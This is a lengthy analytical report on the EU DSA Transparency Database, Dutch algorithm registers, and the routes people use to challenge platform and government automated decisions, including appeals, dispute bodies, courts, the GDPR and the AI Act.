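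The Commission receives both sets of figures, so it could compare them itself and ask each platform to explain the gaps. On 2 December 2026 it held a workshop with the largest platforms and search engines and with national regulators. According to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*, they discussed the format of the reports, the category labels, data quality and inconsistencies between the reports and the database. The companies and regulators said they were committed to publishing "the most accurate data possible". The Commission's account does not name any platform, correction or deadline. It also describes the database as tracking decisions "almost in real time", which was true of LinkedIn in late 2025, but X's records lagged by about a month.

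## Who reads the records, and whether there are too many

According to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* home page, 365 platforms filed 3,714,634,412 statements of reasons in the 180 days to August 2026, or about 20.6 million a day. Even if all of them were true, it isn't obvious who would read them. "Too many records" can describe several different problems, and solving one may not help with the others.

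### Volume, burial and thinness

The simplest problem is that there are more records than a person could read in a lifetime, so readers have to count them, sample them or process them with software.

Records are buried when the ones someone needs are mixed in with far more that they don't. A reporter looking into removed posts about a local election has to search through millions of records about delisted shoes and phone cases. Sorting the records solves this only if the form has a field that separates posts from products and platforms fill it in correctly.

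A record is thin when it contains too little to inform anyone. Brandes found an entry whose facts field held only the French word for "empty". Careful reading can't fix such a record, so someone has to add facts to it or let readers see the material behind it.

These remedies can work against one another. If platforms stopped filing trivial decisions, the rest would be easier to find, but the platforms would decide what was trivial, and outsiders would find it harder to check whether the records were complete. If every record needed a proper explanation, there would be much more to read.

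### The arithmetic of reading

The eight social media platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied filed 630.27 million records from July to December 2025, or about 3.4 million a day. A person who read one record a minute for eight hours a day would read 480. Keeping up would take about 7,100 people working every day, or 10,000 with weekends off. Keeping up with the whole database at its August 2026 rate would take about 43,000 people working every day.

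For comparison, the same eight platforms reported roughly 15,000 human moderators in 2023, based on transparency report figures collected in *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025). The total is rough because platforms count moderators differently, and it includes Meta's staff only once because Meta gave the same number for Facebook and Instagram. Still, there would be nearly half as many readers as moderators being checked.

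Most questions about the records don't require anyone to read that way. To estimate what share of records lack a real explanation, a researcher can draw a random sample. For a margin of error *e* at 95% confidence, the number of records needed is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

where *p* is the true share. In the worst case, when *p* is 0.5, a margin of three percentage points takes 1,067 records. One person could read them in about 18 hours, and the number is practically the same for a million records as for four billion.

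Sampling makes the volume of records manageable, but a sample of that size can easily miss rare records. X filed roughly 220,000 of the 630.27 million records, so a random sample of 1,067 would probably contain none of them. Because every record names its platform, a researcher can solve this by sampling each platform separately. A researcher studying how platforms treat posts in Maltese can't sample by language in the same way, because the language field is optional, and Papaevangelou and Votta found that none of the eight platforms had filled it in during the database's first four months.

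Even drawing the sample takes some technical skill. The table lists the main ways to access the database and the European Commission's rating of the skill each requires.

| Tool | Know-how required | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | Low | Shows totals, with no breakdown by country or language |
| Search page | Not rated | Displays 10,000 results and exports 1,000 |
| Daily download files | Medium | Up to 5 GB for each day |
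| Research API | High | 1,000 records per query, from the last six months only |
| dsa-tdb, a software package | High | Needs a few gigabytes of storage for each day |

A reader without programming skills can at least search the explanations for a word. The daily files come in a smaller "light" version, which omits the facts, the explanations and the countries where a restriction applies, according to the European Commission's FAQ.

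In practice, the readers are people who can program. ITIF's *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025), a report from a US technology think tank, relies on data that its authors extracted and processed in Python. Others work from counts, which take up far less space than the full records. The documentation for the European Commission's *dsa-tdb* package put the storage needed for all the daily files at 4.1 terabytes in October 2024. Maynard's *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, an account of building an independent dashboard, describes using the Commission's monthly files, which count the records for each combination of platform, day, category, ground, automation and restriction. Maynard condensed these into about 24,500 rows, which take up two megabytes and go back to September 2023. The counts include the boxes that platforms ticked but none of the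 text they wrote.

### Mostly shopping listings

Maynard found that Google Shopping files the large majority of statements, hundreds of millions a month, almost all about product listings the service doesn't allow. TikTok, Facebook, Pinterest, Amazon and AliExpress account for most of the rest. The 60 busiest platforms file about 99.97% of the records, and about 300 others file the remainder.

Maynard's figure of a couple of billion statements a month looks out of date. It is far too high for August 2026, when the official total works out at about 620 million. It would have been nearly right in April 2025, when the search page listed 10.7 billion records, assuming that these covered six months.

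The Commission's pages support the broader point about marketplaces. Its home page lists unsafe or prohibited products and infringements of consumer information rules as the most reported violations after the catch-all category, both of which mainly concern shops. On one page of search results from the DSA Transparency Database in June 2026, all 50 records came from Google Shopping or AliExpress, and 48 were in the catch-all category. A single page is weak evidence, but the eight social media platforms contributed only about a sixth of the August 2026 total if they kept filing at their late-2025 rate.

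Maynard warns that almost any sum across platforms mostly measures Google Shopping. For example, the home page gives 42% as the share of decisions that were fully automated. In late 2025 TikTok marked about 91% of its records as fully automated and Facebook marked none, so the 42% figure describes neither platform and probably reflects shopping listings more than posts. This problem is easy to fix. Readers can pick a platform before they count anything, and the Commission could publish separate headline figures for marketplaces and social media.

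### The 2024 European elections

Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, asked whether the big social media platforms moderated differently around the European Parliament elections of 6–9 June 2024. They had reason to expect a difference, since the platforms' own risk assessments described extra monitoring, dedicated teams and new automated tools. The researchers downloaded 1.58 billion records, covering all the actions that eight platforms reported from 1 March to 31 October, so the number of records evidently did not prevent the study.

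They counted each platform's records per day and measured the average delay between the publication of a post and the decision about it. They divided the eight months into the time before the election, the weeks between the election and Parliament's vote on the Commission President on 18 July, and the time after that vote. For each period they separated the trend from regular cycles and noise. They then measured how steeply the trend rose or fell and how far it dominated the noise:

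Trend strength = 1 − Var(residuals) / Var(trend + residuals)

A value near 1 means a steady trend, and a value near 0 means that random variation swamps it.

On most platforms, the number of records rose somewhat faster between the two votes than before, most noticeably on Facebook, but the researchers considered the changes modest. They also checked whether platforms had delayed decisions on election posts, but did not find that many decisions from September onwards concerned posts from around the two votes.

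The researchers then looked for dates when several platforms' counts shifted. Five platforms shifted on 29 June, when the EU adopted sanctions against Belarus, and three on 19 July, when a faulty CrowdStrike update disabled Windows computers worldwide. Tessa and colleagues suggest that these events may explain the shifts, but this is hard to accept because there is important news on most days, and 19 July was also the day after the vote on the President.

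Finally, they compared each of the eight most prominent spikes with the surrounding weeks. Only one had a visible connection with elections. On 11 September LinkedIn filed a burst of records about comments from mid-July under the category for negative effects on civic discourse or elections, and people had made nearly all of the decisions. Even this spike might not concern the European vote, since the category covers any election and a US presidential campaign was under way.

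The other spikes were less informative. Facebook's records for 29 September cited section 3.2 of its terms, the same broad section GFF complained about. A YouTube spike on 21 July consisted of advertisements for "other restricted businesses", a heading that covers government documents and official services, among other things.

LinkedIn filed the fewest records of the eight platforms, about 293,000 compared with TikTok's 646 million. The researchers could interpret the spike in its records because LinkedIn had used a precise category.

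The study therefore can't show whether moderation changed. Platforms may have moderated as usual, or they may have taken steps that leave no record, such as assigning a team to watch for trouble. They may also have removed more election posts under labels too broad to reveal it. Or there may have been little to remove, although independent monitors documented election disinformation on major platforms.

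Platforms may well be labelling their records too broadly. In the study's last 100 days, they used the old catch-all category, "scope of platform service", for an average of 41% of their records, only slightly less than the 43% in the database's first 100 days. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn left every optional field blank.

The number of records could also have hidden a change. TikTok filed about 2.6 million a day. If it had removed 10,000 more election posts a day, its total would have risen by 0.4%, far too little to stand out in a trend. A count of the elections category alone might have shown the increase, but only if TikTok had filed the posts under that category.

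In 2024 the Commission opened formal proceedings against Facebook and Instagram over risks to civic discourse and elections. Tessa and colleagues point out that the alleged shortcomings weren't visible in the database, so the Commission presumably had other evidence.

### What the database can answer

*Big data, small answers* (Groesch, Birrer and colleagues, 2025) examines an even larger set, 3.52 billion records covering 20 months, and reaches a harsher verdict. The DSA gives the database three purposes: transparency, scrutiny of moderation decisions, and monitoring the spread of illegal content. Groesch and colleagues used exploratory statistical models to study how severe restrictions were, when platforms classed content as illegal, and how fast they acted. They conclude that the database falls short of its purposes, and that its form, guidelines and access tools hinder users even before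 they analyse a record. They recommend improvements and a review of the purposes themselves.

Using the register to monitor illegal content looks unrealistic. A platform files a record only when it acts, so the register omits illegal content that stays online. A rise in removals could mean that more illegal content is spreading or that the platform is catching more of it.

Papaevangelou and Votta are more hopeful. They judge the database by what they call observability, outsiders' ability to keep watching how platforms behave instead of relying on occasional disclosures. In 439 million records from the first four months, they found that platforms had applied 99.13% of decisions across the whole EU or the European Economic Area, which also includes Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Automated decisions were faster. Decisions that applied only in particular countries were more likely to involve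 people and took longer, with a median of more than 30 days for TikTok in France. Papaevangelou and Votta credit the database with exposing the contradiction between X's records and its reports on automation.

They acknowledge many of the same faults as Groesch and colleagues, including missing languages and unreliable self-reporting. Unannounced technical changes to the database once forced them to restart their data collection.

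Much of the disagreement is about what standard to judge the database by. Groesch and colleagues hold it to the goals in the law, while Papaevangelou and Votta compare it with what outsiders could see before, which was very little. Both can be right, because the database is much better for studying how platforms organise moderation than for finding out how they handled a particular subject. Territory is a required field with a definite answer, so researchers can count how many decisions apply in one country, provided the entries are true. To find out whether a removed post concerned an election, they have to rely on categories and free text, where platforms can be vague.

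### Language models as readers

Better software might extract more information from the free text. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) describes two earlier projects that linked records to platforms' rules. Aspromonte and colleagues had language models explain statements of reasons using relevant sections of the platform's terms. Eßer and Spanakis matched TikTok's statements to the closest clause in its terms. After labelling 100 statements, they concluded that both statements and clauses were often broad, many of them catch-all phrases.

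For the post that TikTok removed for harassment, such a tool could find the harassment policy and quote the passage on insults. A reader would learn more about the rule but nothing about the post. The model might also write that the post probably insulted another user. This guess would look like the reason that TikTok failed to give, and nobody could check it against the database.

Ranucci and colleagues examined how well the database's categories fit the rules. They collected 447 policy documents from 31 large services, split them into passages, and had GPT-4.1 decide which categories each passage addressed, with 20 worked examples in the prompt. One author labelled 75 passages without seeing the model's answers. The model's precision was 0.298, so fewer than a third of the categories it assigned matched the author's. Its recall, the share of the author's categories that it found, was 0.425.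 The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.351.

These results are poor, but the model may not be the only cause. The only human reader had no formal legal training, and the categories overlap. GPT-4.1 also dates from 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

No model can resolve the overlap between categories, though. The keywords under the current catch-all category, "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", include nudity, age restrictions and goods that a platform doesn't permit, although separate categories exist for protecting minors and for prohibited products. Anything a platform's terms forbid violates those terms, even if it also fits a more specific category, so the platform can truthfully choose either label. The vague records in the election study therefore seem to result at least partly from a fault in the form rather than from evasion. Ranucci and colleagues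 recommend more required fields and different forms for different types of service. Wikipedia's rules, for example, matched only two of the 14 categories that name a specific kind of content.

Software is more useful for handling the volume of records. A language model could read all the explanations a platform filed in a week and report which ones repeat the same paragraph, or when the wording changed. Maynard's *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons* page lets people query the counts without using a language model or writing code. The same site also covers the platforms' transparency reports.

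But filtering can magnify small errors. On 10 May 2024, TikTok filed more than 12,000 records with decisions dated before the post was published. They made up about 0.1% of that day's records, but someone who filtered for the fastest decisions would see them first.

Only the platforms can supply the missing facts. Tessa and colleagues suggest that regulators choose a small set of valuable fields and require platforms to fill them in consistently, especially for decisions related to risks such as election interference. They also want regulators to ask for clarification when a platform's records don't match what it says it did. Under Article 40 of the DSA, researchers can apply for access to platforms' internal data, which could include the moderated content itself. This would make up for the lack of detail in the records, but only for the researchers who get access.

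### Expert readers and a small register

Other scholars share Kemper and Kolkman's view that transparency needs a critical audience. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, cite a 2014 review by Meijer, who thought disclosure could help hold organisations to account if somebody could understand what they published. They also cite Norval and colleagues, who suggest designing a disclosure like an interface, for the people who will use it, because an overly technical one can leave them powerless.

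The Transparency Database has a small critical audience. Trujillo and Cresci, who work in Pisa, co-wrote the election study and both comparisons between the records and the platforms' reports, so a good deal of the published checking depends on one group. They can interpret the records, but they can't make a platform answer. X was still filing much the same implausible records in late 2025, two years after researchers first pointed them out. In *What can the Digital Services Act do for you*, Albert considers the DSA's tools insufficient for journalists, researchers and activists who want to uncover the full evidence behind platforms' practices.

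Government registers are much easier for such readers to get through. One person spending five minutes on each record could read the 1,507 that Das and Guha found in the Dutch national register in about sixteen working days. If the only thing missing were capable readers with enough time, such readers should learn a lot from a register this small.

De Troya and colleagues tested roughly this in a Dutch city whose register listed 18 systems in use. They chose the entry for Avola, software that applies coded welfare rules and advises caseworkers on whether someone qualifies for benefits. The entry is fuller than The Hague's entry for self-employed applicants, and covers the data, the legal basis, the caseworker's role and the complaints procedure. In it, the city also says it has assessed the effects on privacy and fundamental rights.

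Eight people took part in the study: four municipal employees, two staff members of a municipal ombudsman and two people from civil society organisations. Six of them attended three-hour mapping workshops, where they marked what was missing or unclear on a map of the system that the researchers had drawn mainly from the register. The researchers combined the six maps and applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering. Analysts using this method start with a loss to prevent, such as refusing benefits to someone who is entitled to them. They then map who controls and checks what, and look for ways those controls could fail.

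The register left the ombudsman and civil society staff with more questions than answers. The civil society staff couldn't tell what type of algorithm Avola was, who had taken part in the assessments, or whether the assessments still applied to the current version. They also wondered what the system's incident reports contained and whether anyone acted on them. One ombudsman employee said the register gives "the illusion of explanatory power". Ombudsman staff were less interested in how the system worked than in what happened to the citizen, and one noticed that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map.

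In one hypothetical failure that the researchers worked out, Avola gives the wrong advice because the personal data is out of date. The caseworker trusts the advice because the software seems only to apply the law, and someone loses benefits. If the city never analyses complaints together, it may not notice that other people have had the same problem. A study of eight people and one system can't show how common such gaps are. But the participants were the sort of readers that Kemper and Kolkman had in mind, and they had hours to spend on a single entry.

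The researchers also obtained the full assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights, which the register mentions but doesn't include. One question in it was how the city measured errors. The answer was that they happen, but that this is "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

The missing error rate is harder to fix than the lack of detail in the TikTok entry. TikTok had the post when it made the decision and could have explained what was wrong with it. Even if the city published its whole assessment, an expert with unlimited time wouldn't find an error rate in it. Unless Avola's supplier kept its own figures, someone would have to start counting errors before any register could include them.

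## How people challenge automated decisions

Unlike most readers of the Transparency Database, a person whose post was removed has the post itself and a right to complain about its removal. Under the DSA, that person can go to the platform, an independent dispute body or a court. A resident who disputes a public authority's decision can file an objection and then go to court, and can use data protection law to find out how the authority reached the decision.

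### The notice and the internal complaint

After receiving the notice, a platform user has at least six months to complain to the platform, electronically and free of charge, under Article 20 of the DSA (Council of the European Union text). If the complaint contains sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. It must give reasons for its answer and mention that the user can turn to an out-of-court body. Qualified staff must supervise these answers, so software cannot decide a complaint alone. People who report a post have the same right to complain if the platform leaves it up.

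To complain effectively, users need to know which post the platform restricted, which rule it applied and what it thought was wrong. Suppose the TikTok post removed for harassment quoted an insult to criticise it. The user who posted it could explain this properly only after learning which words TikTok objected to. The public entry gives the rule, which the user should already know from the notice, but not the words. The database has nothing for people who want a post taken down, because a platform files an entry only when it restricts something.

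HateAid, a German organisation that counsels people affected by online abuse, tested the whole complaints process for *Rights without reach* (2025). Between April 2024 and July 2025, its staff sent five large platforms reports of 301 items that its lawyers considered illegal, made 134 internal complaints and took 50 cases to out-of-court bodies. The sample isn't representative, but it reveals practical obstacles that don't appear in the platforms' own totals.

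The missing information was often very basic. TikTok's acknowledgements had no reference number, so anyone with several open reports could not tell which one an answer concerned. X's acknowledgements were equally generic. Facebook and Instagram did much better, emailing a reference number and a copy of the report. YouTube never communicated a decision on 48% of the reports in 2024 and 34% in 2025, and it had no complaint procedure for comments.

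Some users who reach the complaint form may be unable to make their case. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*). The platforms' appeal processes did not appear to accept explanations or supporting evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. A user of such a form could not explain, for example, that an insult was a quotation.

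It is unclear whether people review complaints. In 2024, TikTok answered 76% of HateAid's complaints after exactly 30 minutes. HateAid suspects that software decided the complaints, although TikTok might send its answers in batches.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Internal complaints are by far the most common way to challenge a platform's decision. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions in two years, and platforms reversed 30%, almost 50 million, restoring posts or accounts for a great many people. Large platforms already offered appeals before the DSA, so not every reversal is due to the law.

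A platform can reverse 30% of the decisions that users appeal and still have a much lower error rate across all its decisions. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts, 50 of them wrongly, and users appeal 30 of the wrong removals and 70 of the right ones. If the reviewers judge every appeal correctly, they reverse 30 of the 100 appealed removals, or 30%. The error rate is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%.

The two rates differ because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. If *e* is the error rate, *w* the share of wrong removals that people appeal and *r* the share of right removals that they appeal, then with perfect reviewers

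reversal rate = *ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*r*)

In the example, *e* is 0.05, *w* is 0.6 and *r* is about 0.074. The reversal rate equals the error rate only if *w* and *r* are equal, meaning that people are as likely to appeal when the platform was right as when it was wrong.

An outsider can't calculate the 5% error rate from the appeals. The 30 correct reversals show that at least 3% of the removals were wrong. Nobody appealed the other 900 removals, and any number of them could have been wrong, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 93%. Someone would have to review a random sample of the unappealed removals to narrow that range.

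The Transparency Database provides the number of decisions, which is one part of calculating the share that users appeal. Its search page listed 10.7 billion records in April 2025, so users appealed fewer than 2% of restrictions over the two years. Most of the records probably concern shopping listings, though, and the share appealed could be much higher for social media posts.

A falling reversal rate can be just as misleading, because it can suggest that first decisions have improved when they have become worse. Facebook upheld 37.5% of HateAid's internal complaints in 2024 and 6% in 2025. Over the same period, the share of reported items that Facebook removed after a first report fell from 65% to 41%. On HateAid's legal assessment, Facebook was making more mistakes and correcting fewer of them. HateAid chose the items and judged them itself, so Facebook might dispute this.

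### Taking the dispute outside the platform

A user who disputes the platform's decision can go to an out-of-court dispute settlement body under Article 21. National regulators certify these bodies, which must be independent of platforms and users. The user chooses one and pays nothing or a nominal fee. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses does not have to cover the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith. The body has 90 days to decide, or 180 in highly complex cases.

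These bodies can't impose a binding settlement, but platforms must "engage, in good faith" with them. In Bovens's terms, they are forums that can question and judge a platform but have little power to impose consequences.

In the first half of 2025, the bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed, according to the European Commission. Internal appeals outnumbered these disputes by more than 20,000 to one, assuming the appeals were spread evenly over the two years.

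Appeals Centre Europe, a body in Dublin, received nearly 10,000 disputes in its first ten months, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025). It received 43,000 between October 2025 and September 2026, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

Staff at a dispute body need to see the post, which they cannot get from the Transparency Database. The user can send a link if the post is still online, but if the platform has removed it, often only the platform has a copy. One photographer in Czechia complained that Facebook had removed an artistic nude in which both nipples were blurred. The Appeals Centre examined the picture, found that it followed Meta's rules and recommended restoring it for adults. Meta did so in March 2026, about three months after the photographer submitted the dispute. A public entry citing the nudity policy could not have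 settled the case, because the entry would have been the same whether or not the nipples were blurred.

### Winning because the platform sent nothing

When the Appeals Centre accepts a dispute, it asks the platform for the content. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the Centre may issue a "default decision" in the user's favour without judging whether the platform was right.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. Staff reviewed the content in 2,907 cases, overturning the platform in 1,714 and agreeing with it in 1,193. Another 7,378 cases went to the user by default, mostly because requests went unanswered. The platform therefore lost 59% of the cases that staff reviewed, but 88% of all decided cases. The higher figure is a poor measure of bad moderation because most of the cases it counts are defaults.

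The chance of a real review depended heavily on what the user wanted.

| What the user wanted | Eligible disputes | Cases decided on content | Platform overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their account back | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Their own content back | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Someone else's content removed | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

People who had lost an account had the most at stake and by far the worst chance of a review. The Appeals Centre asks platforms for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, and they sometimes reply that they cannot find it. This may be true, since *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that some platforms struggle to follow a moderation decision from start to finish in their internal systems. A platform could therefore file a public record of a suspension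 and later be unable to produce the post that led to it.

Even the 59% is not an error rate. About half of the reviewed cases concerned alleged hate speech that platforms had left up, and more than 1,000 came from three campaigning organisations, which know the rules and presumably pick strong cases. By the November 2026 report, the share had risen to 74%. Platforms may have become worse, but the mix of cases had also changed. Fraud and scams were the most common subject from April to September 2026. In the earlier report, the Appeals Centre had overturned platforms in 36 of the 45 cases about suspected scams that platforms had left up.

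YouTube has cooperated least. It sent the Appeals Centre no content during the centre's first ten months, and the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025). YouTube replied that the Appeals Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share user data, as The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases* reported. The two later signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube sent its first items. But between October 2025 and September 2026, the Appeals Centre requested more than 850 pieces of content from Google, YouTube's owner, and received two. Some of those requests may have come before the agreement, but privacy no longer seems to fully explain why YouTube shares so little.

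Other bodies have had similar trouble. User Rights, a body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded in 2025. In cases about restricted content where it expected the platform to supply the material, it made 66% of its decisions without the necessary information, and nearly all of those decisions favoured the user. When it carried out a substantive legal review, platforms still lost 72.1% of cases. Two of the article's five authors work at User Rights, which has an interest in showing that it is needed, but the article reports procedural and substantive wins separately.

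The dispute bodies also cause some of the delay. Half of HateAid's 50 cases had no decision after at least 90 days. The Maltese body ADROIT had decided none of its eleven cases, and the Austrian body RTR had decided one of fourteen.

### After a decision in the user's favour

Because the rulings aren't binding, a user can win and still not get the post back. Eder and colleagues report that the outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok, but in only about 13% at Meta's platforms. These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform and nothing had to change. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and less than 7% at Meta.

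Many users succeed without a ruling, because User Rights sends the platform the user's explanation at the start of a case and the platform can then reverse its decision. This happened in 35.8% of completed cases, but the share was more than half at one platform and only about 2% at another. An independent body can therefore be useful even without binding powers, if the platform is willing to reconsider.

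Platforms must publish in their transparency reports the number and outcomes of these disputes, and the share of rulings they implemented. Like some of their other figures, these totals can be unreliable. X reported that it received no disputes from October 2024 to March 2025, although HateAid had brought two against it in that period. One dispute body forwarded its case to X only months later, but the other told HateAid that it had forwarded its case in time. HateAid could spot the discrepancy because it had its own record of its filings.

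### Courts and regulators

Users can go to court at any stage, without first complaining to the platform or a dispute body. Unlike a dispute body, a court can order a platform to act. According to Verfassungsblog (2021), published before the DSA became law, courts often grant preliminary measures quickly, but the financial risk is €3,000 to €5,000. That is a lot to risk over a deleted comment, though it may be worth it for someone whose income depends on an account.

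A court needs evidence of what the user posted and when, what the platform did, and what the user had told the platform. HateAid found this hard to collect on TikTok, where comments show a relative time such as "two weeks ago" rather than a date. The public database might help, because each entry includes the dates of the post and the restriction. But the user would have to find the right entry and prove that it was about their post.

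Users can also complain to a regulator under Article 53 to challenge how a platform behaves, though not to recover a post. Bundesnetzagentur's *Activity report 2025* (2026) records 2,033 such complaints to the German regulator in 2025. The regulator forwarded 237 of them to Ireland, where many large platforms have their European headquarters. The regulator's complaint form warns that it isn't responsible for getting illegal content removed. In June 2026, Bundesnetzagentur's *Bericht des Digital Services Coordinator* (2026) listed insufficient reasons for restrictions among the main subjects of complaint.

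### A resident against a public authority

The florist in The Hague whose benefit application failed would first object to the city, which must reconsider its decision. If the city stands by it, the florist can appeal to an administrative court. The court can annul the decision, which makes this route stronger than taking a dispute with a platform to an out-of-court body.

A good objection would identify the eligibility rule the application failed and the figure on the form that caused the failure. The rejection letter should state both. If it doesn't, the florist can use the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to request the personal data the city holds. For certain decisions made by software alone, the GDPR also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

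The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, explained what this phrase requires in a case about a phone contract, summarised in its *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An Austrian operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. The refusal was puzzling because her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

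The court ruled that the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer could understand which of her data it had used and how. Disclosing the algorithm would not be enough, because she could hardly be expected to work this out from it. The court suggested telling people how much the result would have changed with different data. The florist, for example, might learn that the application would have passed if last year's profit had been €2,000 lower.

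The ruling also requires a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets to show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access in such cases.

By this standard, a register entry is not an explanation, because it can describe the general procedure but not which figure mattered in the florist's case or what would have changed the outcome. Only the city, or a supplier working for it, can apply the rules to the florist's own form.

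The florist may not be entitled to this explanation, though, because the city says in its entry that it makes no automatic decision based on the algorithm. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The florist could try a similar argument about the benefit software, but would need evidence of how closely staff follow its result.

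Article 86 of the AI Act would suit the florist better because it also covers decisions an official bases on an AI system's output. People can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure, and only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

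Eligibility for public benefits is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. But the city or its supplier might argue that software that only compares a form with fixed rules is not AI, or that its task is too narrow to be high-risk. Article 86 will also have little practical effect until December 2027, because the high-risk rules have been postponed until then. Even a full explanation would not reverse the rejection, and it might arrive after the deadline for objecting. The GDPR, for example, normally gives an organisation a month to answer, and longer in complex cases. The florist would do better to object at once and add arguments later.

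A register entry is most useful before a challenge begins. A rejection letter may not mention software, and people who don't know software was involved have no reason to ask how it works. An entry that lists the system's data sources, such as the one for the Maatwerkscan, also shows a claimant what to request and check. An entry in the EU's future database could help further, because it would be good evidence that Article 86 applies to the system. People challenging police or migration decisions will not get this help, because the systems used in those areas go in the database's restricted section.

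### Whether the public record makes a difference

Users' appeals against platform decisions seem to depend on individual notices and on someone with the power to reverse a decision or at least recommend doing so. If the Commission closed the Transparency Database, users would still get notices and could still complain to platforms, dispute bodies and courts. Without the notices, many users would not know what to challenge.

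The appeal figures can't prove this because the rights to notice and complaint took effect at about the same time as the database, so a rise in appeals could not be attributed to any one of them. But the dispute bodies' priorities suggest the same conclusion. The ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), from ten certified bodies, divides a dispute into six stages, from making users aware of their rights to implementing the decision, and the public database is not part of any of them. It calls for platforms to direct users to the bodies, share content and report what they did after a ruling.

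Publicity seems to matter more. In *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, the Appeals Centre's chief executive, Hughes (2026), writes that the centre received 128 disputes on the day it launched its second report in May 2026, its highest number from individuals in one day. This is one day's figure from an interested party, but it fits his view that people use these bodies once they know about them.

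The public database helped with one challenge, because GFF based its complaint about Meta's explanations on entries in it. The entries suggested that Meta gave many people the same kind of poor explanation, which a single Facebook user's notice could not have shown. GFF had lawyers who knew what to look for, and it was challenging Meta's general practice. If the complaint succeeds, future users may get better notices, but that would not in itself restore anyone's post.

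Appeals can also produce better evidence than the database, because someone has looked at the post. The Slovak organisation digiQ took posts attacking Roma people, migrants and other groups to the Appeals Centre, which overturned the platform's decision in 84% of the digiQ cases where it reviewed the content. Most of the posts were in Slovak, and platforms' filters had missed them or nobody had assessed them. The Appeals Centre passed these cases and those of two other organisations to the Commission and national regulators for a report on systemic risks. The Transparency Database could not have revealed this pattern, because platforms had left the posts up.

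## What registers have changed in practice

Having to fill in a register could make officials more careful, even if no outsider reads the entry. Published entries could also help journalists, auditors and regulators stop a harmful system. Interviews with Dutch officials suggest that registering does change how some of them work. Examples of a system that ended because someone read about it in a register are much harder to find.

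### Inside public organisations

For *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) analysed 33 policy documents and interviewed 27 people about Dutch registers. The interviewees worked for public bodies that publish entries or for oversight authorities and watchdog groups, the registers' most likely expert readers.

The expert readers did not find the registers useful, and Nieuwenhuizen confirmed that public bodies disclose selectively. Peljto and colleagues report from the study that most municipalities had registered nothing and that hardly any entries included an assessment of fundamental rights. A watchdog group checking whether a city's fraud software discriminated would probably have found no entry, or one with no assessment of that risk.

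The officials who wrote the entries benefited more from them. They had to consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks. Suppose a welfare department has used the same scoring software for eight years, and the person who bought it has retired. To write the entry, someone has to find the contract, talk to a lawyer and write down a legal basis. If there isn't one, the department has discovered a problem. Nieuwenhuizen therefore calls registers "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" for public organisations, although she doesn't think they are currently a meaningful tool for transparency.

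*How to gain more insight into your own algorithms?* (Digital Government, 2026) describes how registration affected the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets, a regulator with 15 entries in the national register. Registering forced its staff to agree on what counts as an algorithm and led them to update and expand an internal list. That list may be more useful for oversight than the public entries, which describe some algorithms only in broad terms so that companies can't learn how the authority catches them. But the account comes from two people at the authority, on a government website that promotes the register, and they don't mention any algorithm that the authority changed or dropped.

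van Vliet, Schuitemaker and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Implementing Algorithm Registers*, studied the register's internal effects at six Dutch public organisations. Peljto and colleagues consider the findings similar to Nieuwenhuizen's. The main product of the six cases was a recommended process for introducing a register, which suggests that organisations were still working out how to do it. A companion paper, *Realizing the Accountability of Algorithms in the Public Sector* (2024), also used six case studies and found that practices for managing registers were "rarely mature". It modelled the procedures that each organisation used or only envisaged, so part of what it describes had not yet happened.

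None of this research measures how many systems officials changed or stopped after registering them. Nieuwenhuizen herself calls the disciplining effect "potential". People who have spent months filling a register also have a motive to believe the work was worthwhile.

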